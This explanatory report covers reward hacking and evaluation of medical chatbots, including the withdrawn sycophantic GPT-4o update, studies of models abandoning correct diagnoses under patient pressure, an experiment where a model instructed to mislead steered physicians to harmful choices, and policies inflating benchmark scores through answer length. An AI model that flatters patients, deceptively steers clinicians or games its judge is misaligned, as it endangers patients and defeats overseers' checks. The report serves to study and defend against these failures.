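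Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the prediction model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals because users rarely reward them. In medicine, this could penalise a chatbot for declining to recommend antibiotics for a cold.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for this or similar harms received more thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it. A reward based on thumbs-up could therefore favour this behaviour, although the ratings don't show that approval caused it.

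### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably added to the shift. It did not publish an experiment that separates the causes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

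Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests covered health and suicide, but they mostly looked for direct harm involving malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

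The last decision is the most relevant to a medical developer. The trial measured approval, which the update had trained the model to earn, so it was not an independent check, and its numbers didn't cover what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up,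 but patients can still be satisfied with advice that missed a cancer.

### Patients who disagree with the diagnosis

More recent models still give in to patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases, each told in the first person. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was one of the plausible wrong answers from the original exam question or case report.

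The two newest commercial models adopted these plausible wrong answers less often, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, often to one that neither side had suggested before. A test that counts only agreement with the patient would not detect most of these changes.

When the patient expressed doubt without proposing a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. They seem to have reacted to the disapproval itself, as one would expect from models trained to please, but the experiment doesn't show how they acquired this tendency.

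In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) applied more pressure, using 600 scripted conversations that begin with an unsafe belief and escalate over five turns, from personal experience to a direct demand for agreement. Across 20 models and four sets of instructions, the share of replies that supported the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% in the first turn to 75.7% in the last. The models did worst when patients with symptoms resisted seeking care. Telling a model not to be sycophantic lowered the average share over all five turns from 58.0% to 43.9%.

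These rates are much higher than those Manoranjan and colleagues reported, partly because the judge counted any reply that supported the belief as unsafe, even if it also contained warnings. Many of the models were also small or old. The best one, GPT-5.4-Mini, supported the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies.

Rankings can also depend on the test. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test that mainly measured agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on a test of social forms of sycophancy. The developer of a medical model needs tests in which patients resist the particular advice the model is supposed to give.

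Neither medical study trained a model on patients' approval. But a patient who demands agreement will probably approve when the model gives in, so rewarding that approval would make the model give in more often. In the experiment that gave half credit for agreeing with the patient, the model did learn to give in.

The harm may become clear only after the patient has acted on the advice. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose chatbot persuaded him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make his condition worse. If he had been asked to rate those conversations at the time, he might well have rated them positively. Two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited told his son that the chatbot was wrong. Riley eventually agreed to treatment, but too late, and he died of the cancer.

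### Doctors as a safeguard

Some developers might accept a weaker reward if a doctor reviews the advice before anyone acts on it. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard by measuring how well doctors resist a model that the researchers had instructed to mislead them. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment doesn't test reward hacking or show how often training produces a model that misleads.

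The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight disciplines, and all worked in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made a series of decisions about anonymised cases from this field with the help of an AI model. Each physician used the same model in two conditions. It was instructed to steer the physician towards correct options in one and towards harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

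| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

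A policy that has learned to exploit its judge may be less dangerous than this model, because it is trained to win approval rather than to bring about a particular harmful decision. But its errors might look just as plausible, since they would be the ones that survived training against a judge. Either way, the results are a strong reason not to rely on a doctor's final approval as the only protection.

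### When human judgement helps

The same experiment also suggests that doctors' expertise helps most when they form a view independently. Experts had decided which options were correct and which were harmful in each case before anyone consulted the misleading model, and their judgments made it possible to measure the harm. The physicians who went wrong were also working in their own field, but they made their decisions while talking to the model.

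When clinicians grade a policy's answers, a developer can have each clinician read the patient's question and write down how urgent it is and what the answer must contain before seeing the answer. Research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* supports this order. Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it.

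Raters also need time and sources. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the correct answers came from people with no time limit, while evaluators with three minutes misjudged more than 40% of answers even before RLHF. The researchers did not vary the time limit, so its exact effect is unknown. For a medical answer, a rater should have the patient's relevant history, the current guideline and a drug reference, and should open the sources the answer cites. A rater who lacks the information to decide should be able to say so, because a forced guess will tend to reward the more confident answer.

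Specialists are worth paying to check for the severe failures in the harm table. A pharmacist can check drug interactions and an emergency physician can check urgent referrals, whereas a paid rater without medical training might approve a confidently stated mistake in either. These raters can still judge whether an answer is readable and responds to the question.

Patients know best whether they understood the advice and could follow it. Their ratings are more useful for finding conversations to review than as a reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so clinicians could start with those conversations. They should also read a sample of the answers that got a thumbs-up, since some may be dangerously reassuring.

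Follow-up can reveal mistakes that nobody could see in the conversation. If patients consent, a developer could contact them a week or a month later and ask what they did, whether they saw a doctor and what the diagnosis was. Since emergencies are rare, the developer should concentrate on conversations with possible warning signs. The people harmed most may be the least likely to reply, so medical records are a better source where the developer can obtain them lawfully.

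Outcomes arrive too late to serve as a reward, but they can show which failures the rubric and harm table left out, so the developer can add them before the next run.

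## Checking the finished model without relying on the judge

After training, the developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough for patients. The developer can't rely on the training judge's score for this, because the model was trained to raise it. If the developer used the reference panel's scores to pick a checkpoint, the panel is no longer fully independent either, because picking the highest-scoring checkpoint also favors those the panel overrates.

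The final tests should therefore use criteria, judges and people that had no part in training. The table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Only a model that has passed the first four should advise real patients.

| Stage | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | whether the policy learned more than how to satisfy its training rubrics | dangers that no criterion mentions |
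| Judges from other model families | gains that depend on one judge's mistakes | mistakes that the models share |
| Blind comparison without a rubric | harm from gaps in the rubric | rare dangers |
| Clinicians' review, weighted towards severe cases | how often the model makes the mistakes in the harm table | what patients leave out, and what they do with the advice |
| Supervised use with patients | problems that arise only in real conversations | errors too rare to appear in the reviewed cases |

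### Why another rubric score is weak evidence

Developers who train on rubrics often report a HealthBench score afterwards. The test can use the same questions, criteria writers, judge and format as the training reward. Keeping the training questions out of the test prevents only the overlap in questions.

The overlap in form is the hardest to avoid. HealthBench and most training rubrics give points mainly for including certain content, and add them up. A policy that has learned to mention more things will score higher on both, whether or not its advice has improved. That happened in the ProRubric experiment, where training on a weighted sum raised HealthBench coverage but more than halved the score on physicians' held-out criteria.

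If a model was trained on similar rubrics, its HealthBench score mostly measures how many of the rubric items its answers cover. A low score is still a bad sign, but a patient may be unable to find the one urgent instruction in a high-scoring answer.

### How longer answers gain points

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length. Some of the extra points may be deserved, because asking for detail also changes what the answer contains.

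OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how many points the extra length brought. The adjustment is

adjusted score = score − k × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The rate k is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its difficult subset, HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians use chatbots for.

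The adjustment can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted HealthBench score of the five models in that system card, at 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. After the adjustment it had the lowest, at 50.9.

The same happened to a model from another developer. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Hard of 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, the scores would be roughly 42 and 39, putting KMed-31B ahead. Its developers had not limited answer length in training.

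Length may also explain much of the improvement in the training runs with a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the policy's answers on HealthBench grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training. At OpenAI's rate, that growth corresponds to about 8 points, and the policy had gained about 10 by step 450. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the rate from its own, much stronger models.

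#### Current scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these length-adjusted scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the leading models, so the remaining differences between their scores are a poor measure of quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test better predicted gains on the company's other held-out tests. But HealthBench Professional is built around clinicians' tasks, so it covers only part of what a model that advises patients has to do.

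Scores from different reports are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 33.1 on HealthBench Hard in OpenAI's table and 41.2 in the KMed-31B report, which tested models with their thinking mode off. OpenAI also revised GPT-6 Astra's scores 19 days after publication because it had run the tests with the wrong setting.

#### When developers aim for the adjusted score

A length adjustment can become a target like any other score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system built from several cooperating model agents. Its developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, partly because HealthBench Professional penalises long answers. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score rose. At OpenAI's penalty rate, the cut in length alone adds 4.7 points. The developers also told the system never to cut doses or warning signs, so patients may have lost nothing, but we can't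 tell from the score whether the advice improved.

Short answers don't prove that a model has avoided reward hacking either. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a policy trained with rubric rewards wrote answers averaging 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. The researchers still warn that the policy could have learned other shortcuts. A developer should publish the unadjusted score, the adjusted score and the average length together.

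### Held-out criteria and unfamiliar judges

Clinicians who haven't seen the training rubrics should write the held-out criteria, for questions absent from the policy's training data. They can start from the harm table and name the one or two things that decide whether an answer is safe. *Health-SCORE* recommends adding adversarial cases and reading the answers for repeated or templated text.

HealthBench Consensus comes closer to this than the full benchmark, because it keeps only criteria on which several physicians agreed. Response length hardly affects its scores, at 0.20 points per 500 characters. It can't separate OpenAI's recent models, which all score around 95, but it could still reveal a decline in a smaller model.

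New questions also make it less likely that the model has already seen the answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) uses 65 questions from medical evidence reviews published between July and October 2026. Four models searched the literature and reported what the evidence supports. They scored between 0.84 and 0.90 when they could find the review itself, and between 0.32 and 0.57 on a subset of the questions when Gumus hid the review and blocked later publications. A tight limit on the number of search steps explains some of the difference. Even so, if a model can look up the answers to a test, the test may mostly measure whether it finds them.

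The judges that apply these criteria should come from different model families than the training judge and the policy. In the ProRubric experiment, a judge from the training judge's family missed most of the loss in appropriateness.

Two judges that nearly always agree can still rank models differently. Gumus had a second judge from another model family grade the same answers, and it agreed with the first on 94% of the decisions. Most of the disagreement concerned a penalty for citing an irrelevant source, and that was enough to change the ranking. Gumus also cites a wellness benchmark on which replacing the judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. The developer should report each judge's scores separately, because an average would hide such differences.

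An easy check is to give the judge blank answers. When Gumus did this, the judge penalized the blank answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions. Rewording the criterion fixed the problem. Similarly, if a blank answer earns credit for giving a warning, the judge isn't really checking for one.

### Blind comparisons without a rubric

If every judge uses a rubric, problems that the rubric leaves out can go unnoticed. In this stage, clinicians instead compare two answers to the same question without a rubric. One answer is from the finished model and the other is from the starting model, shown in random order and without labels. The clinicians choose the answer they would rather a patient received. They separately note whether either answer could cause harm, because the better answer can still be dangerous.

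Removing the rubrics alone reversed the preference of Mahmoud and colleagues' model panel. Models can make some of the pairwise comparisons, but two model judges reached opposite conclusions about the ProRubric policy, so clinicians should compare enough pairs to settle such a conflict. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

That is enough to detect a general decline, but not a rare failure such as a missed heart attack.

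### A clinicians' review weighted towards severe cases

To measure rare failures, the developer gives clinicians a much higher share of dangerous cases than patients would bring. The developer must then reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in everyday use.

Suppose that 1% of patients' questions describe an emergency. Clinicians review 500 emergencies and find 25 dangerous answers, and review 500 ordinary questions and find one. The raw result is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%. The estimate for everyday use is

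0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.25%

The developer should report both the 5%, which shows what to fix, and the 0.25%, which helps to estimate how many people the model could harm. The figure for ordinary questions is very uncertain, because one failure among 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 1.1%. The overall rate could therefore be several times higher than the estimate.

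The developer should choose the answers before any clinician sees them and shouldn't replace any later. Gumus fixed 52 answers and the plan for analysing their grades in advance, with digital fingerprints that would reveal any change. Physicians have not graded the answers yet. The set is large enough for its purpose of comparing judges with physicians, but it would be too small for a safety test, because even if clinicians found no dangerous answers among the 52, the true rate could still be as high as 5.6%.

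### From a test to a patient

Clinicians review a finished answer to a written question, but patients leave things out, misunderstand and change their minds. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which people assessed medical situations. The language models did well on their own, but using them did not improve the participants' performance. Du and colleagues also cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues on general rather than medical tasks. Performance fell by 39% on average when users spread incomplete information over several messages instead of giving it all at once.

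A chain of fairly reliable steps can produce this result. Suppose that 70% of patients mention the decisive symptom, the model gives the right advice in 95% of those cases, and 80% of patients follow it. Then

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 53%

of patients do the right thing because of the model. A benchmark that includes the symptom in every question would report 95%. Raising that figure to 99% would bring the share of patients to only 55%, whereas a model that asked better questions could achieve much more.

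Du and colleagues built a test closer to clinical work, with 324 sessions in which a physician makes four requests and the model has to search the patient's record or question the patient. By one of their measures, a session passes only if all four replies reach a set score. If each reply independently had a 90% chance of passing, a model would pass only 66% of sessions. The leading models they tested were still unreliable at the task.

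A product can also do poorly in an independent test even when its developer's models score well on a benchmark. The OpenAI models in both system cards score above 94 on HealthBench Consensus, yet ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in about half of the clear emergencies in Mount Sinai's evaluation. The product and cases differed from those in the benchmark, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why the developer has to test the product as patients will use it.

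Before a wide release, the developer can randomly assign people to decide what to do about a described illness using either the model or whatever they would normally consult. The developer also tests the model alone on the full description. If the model does well alone but its users do no better than the other group, the problem probably lies in the conversation between user and model, in which case more training on medical content would help little.

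### Staged release in Utah

People in such a study only imagine being ill, so the last stage has to involve real patients. Utah offers a recent example. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults who have not had them before. The system can choose only from approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

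1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions every week.

The state's own account describes stricter checks in places. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To move past that stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", such as a pregnancy or severe acne, over hundreds of cases. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month.

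#### What the reviews can detect

Suppose that the system makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases. The chance that n reviewed cases include at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Cases reviewed | Chance that they include a serious error | Chance that a reviewer finds one, if reviewers recognise half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 500 | 39% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

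An error this rare will therefore probably not show up in the first 100 patients. More common problems may, such as patients sending unusable photographs or misreading a question.

The monthly audits could take a long time to include a serious error. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians audited 100 of them, the chance that they had reviewed at least one serious error would reach 70% after a year. By then the system would have made about 12 such errors.

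The agreement threshold doesn't help with rare errors either, because it treats all disagreements alike. Choosing a different cream counts as much as prescribing a cream to a patient who should never use it. Nolla Health reported more than 96% agreement before the pilot, which allows up to 4 disagreements in every 100 cases and doesn't show how serious they were.

The rule about hard stops is closer to what matters, but it can be tested only on patients who have a reason for a hard stop. If 50 of the first 500 patients had such a reason and the system caught all 50, it could still be missing up to 6% of such cases.

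A physician who reviews a prescription also sees only what the patient told the system. If a patient didn't mention that she was pregnant, the prescription would look correct. The developer has to contact patients later to find errors of this kind.

Audits find more serious errors when they concentrate on the riskiest cases. Suppose a simple rule picks out the 10% of cases closest to the system's limits, and these contain 70% of the serious errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about 10% of those errors. The developer still needs a small random sample to find errors in cases the rule doesn't select.

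Acne is a sensible place to start, because most mistakes with these treatments do little harm. A general medical chatbot, however, could injure many people even if harmful advice were rare. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If the advice injured one in a million of them, that would be 230 people every week, and a pilot of a few thousand patients would probably not detect the problem.

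#### Objections from doctors

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how hard it is to agree on how much human review is enough. On April 20, 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous.

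Utah has since tightened the rule for ending full review. Doctronic's system could originally move beyond it after 250 prescriptions in total. The formularies in Utah's pilots contain between about 20 and 200 drugs, so 250 prescriptions could average little more than one per drug on a long list. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250. If physicians find no serious errors among them, the true rate of serious errors for that group is probably below 1.2%. This is much stronger evidence than before, but it is still far from showing a rate as low as one in 1,000. After full review ends, physicians check about 10% of renewals at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

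### What regulators require

Utah's pilot programs must send the state monthly reports. The Nolla Health pilot must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which immediately returns the system to full physician review. A licensed physician remains responsible for every prescription. The company must carry insurance or cover claims itself, and patients keep their right to sue.

These agreements relax only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla Health pilot leaves federal questions open, including whether the system is a medical device and whether it needed review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began. The Utah office says that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority.

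In 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Gumus reports that it proposes testing the device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This is not yet a requirement, but it is good practice because a product's instructions, search tools and dose limits can all change its advice. Testing the model without them may give misleading results.

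None of the Utah office's listed requirements covers how a developer trained the model. A company could meet them without telling anyone which judge supplied the reward or what that judge tends to miss.

### What a developer should disclose

OpenAI's system cards already give the unadjusted score, the adjusted score and the answer length, and the card for GPT-6 Astra notes the correction to its scores. Their health sections don't describe the rewards or judges used to train the models on medical questions, so readers can't tell how closely HealthBench resembles that training. A fuller report would cover the following:

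| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Training judge | the model and version, its instructions, and how the reward combined its verdicts |
| False-acceptance rates | for each failure in the harm table, how many harmful answers the judge saw and how many it approved, both before training and on the finished model's answers |
| Overlap between reward and test | whether they share questions, authors of criteria, judges, model families or form, and whether the developer used the test to choose a checkpoint |
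| Results by severity | the number of mild, moderate and severe failures and of cases tested, with omissions, wrong statements and needless alarm counted separately |
| Length | average answer length before and after training, with adjusted and unadjusted scores |
| Clinicians' review | how the developer chose the cases, how many clinicians read each answer, what they knew about its source and how often they disagreed |
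| Use with patients | how many patients took part, what share of cases a clinician reviewed, how many patients the developer reached afterwards and what had happened to them |
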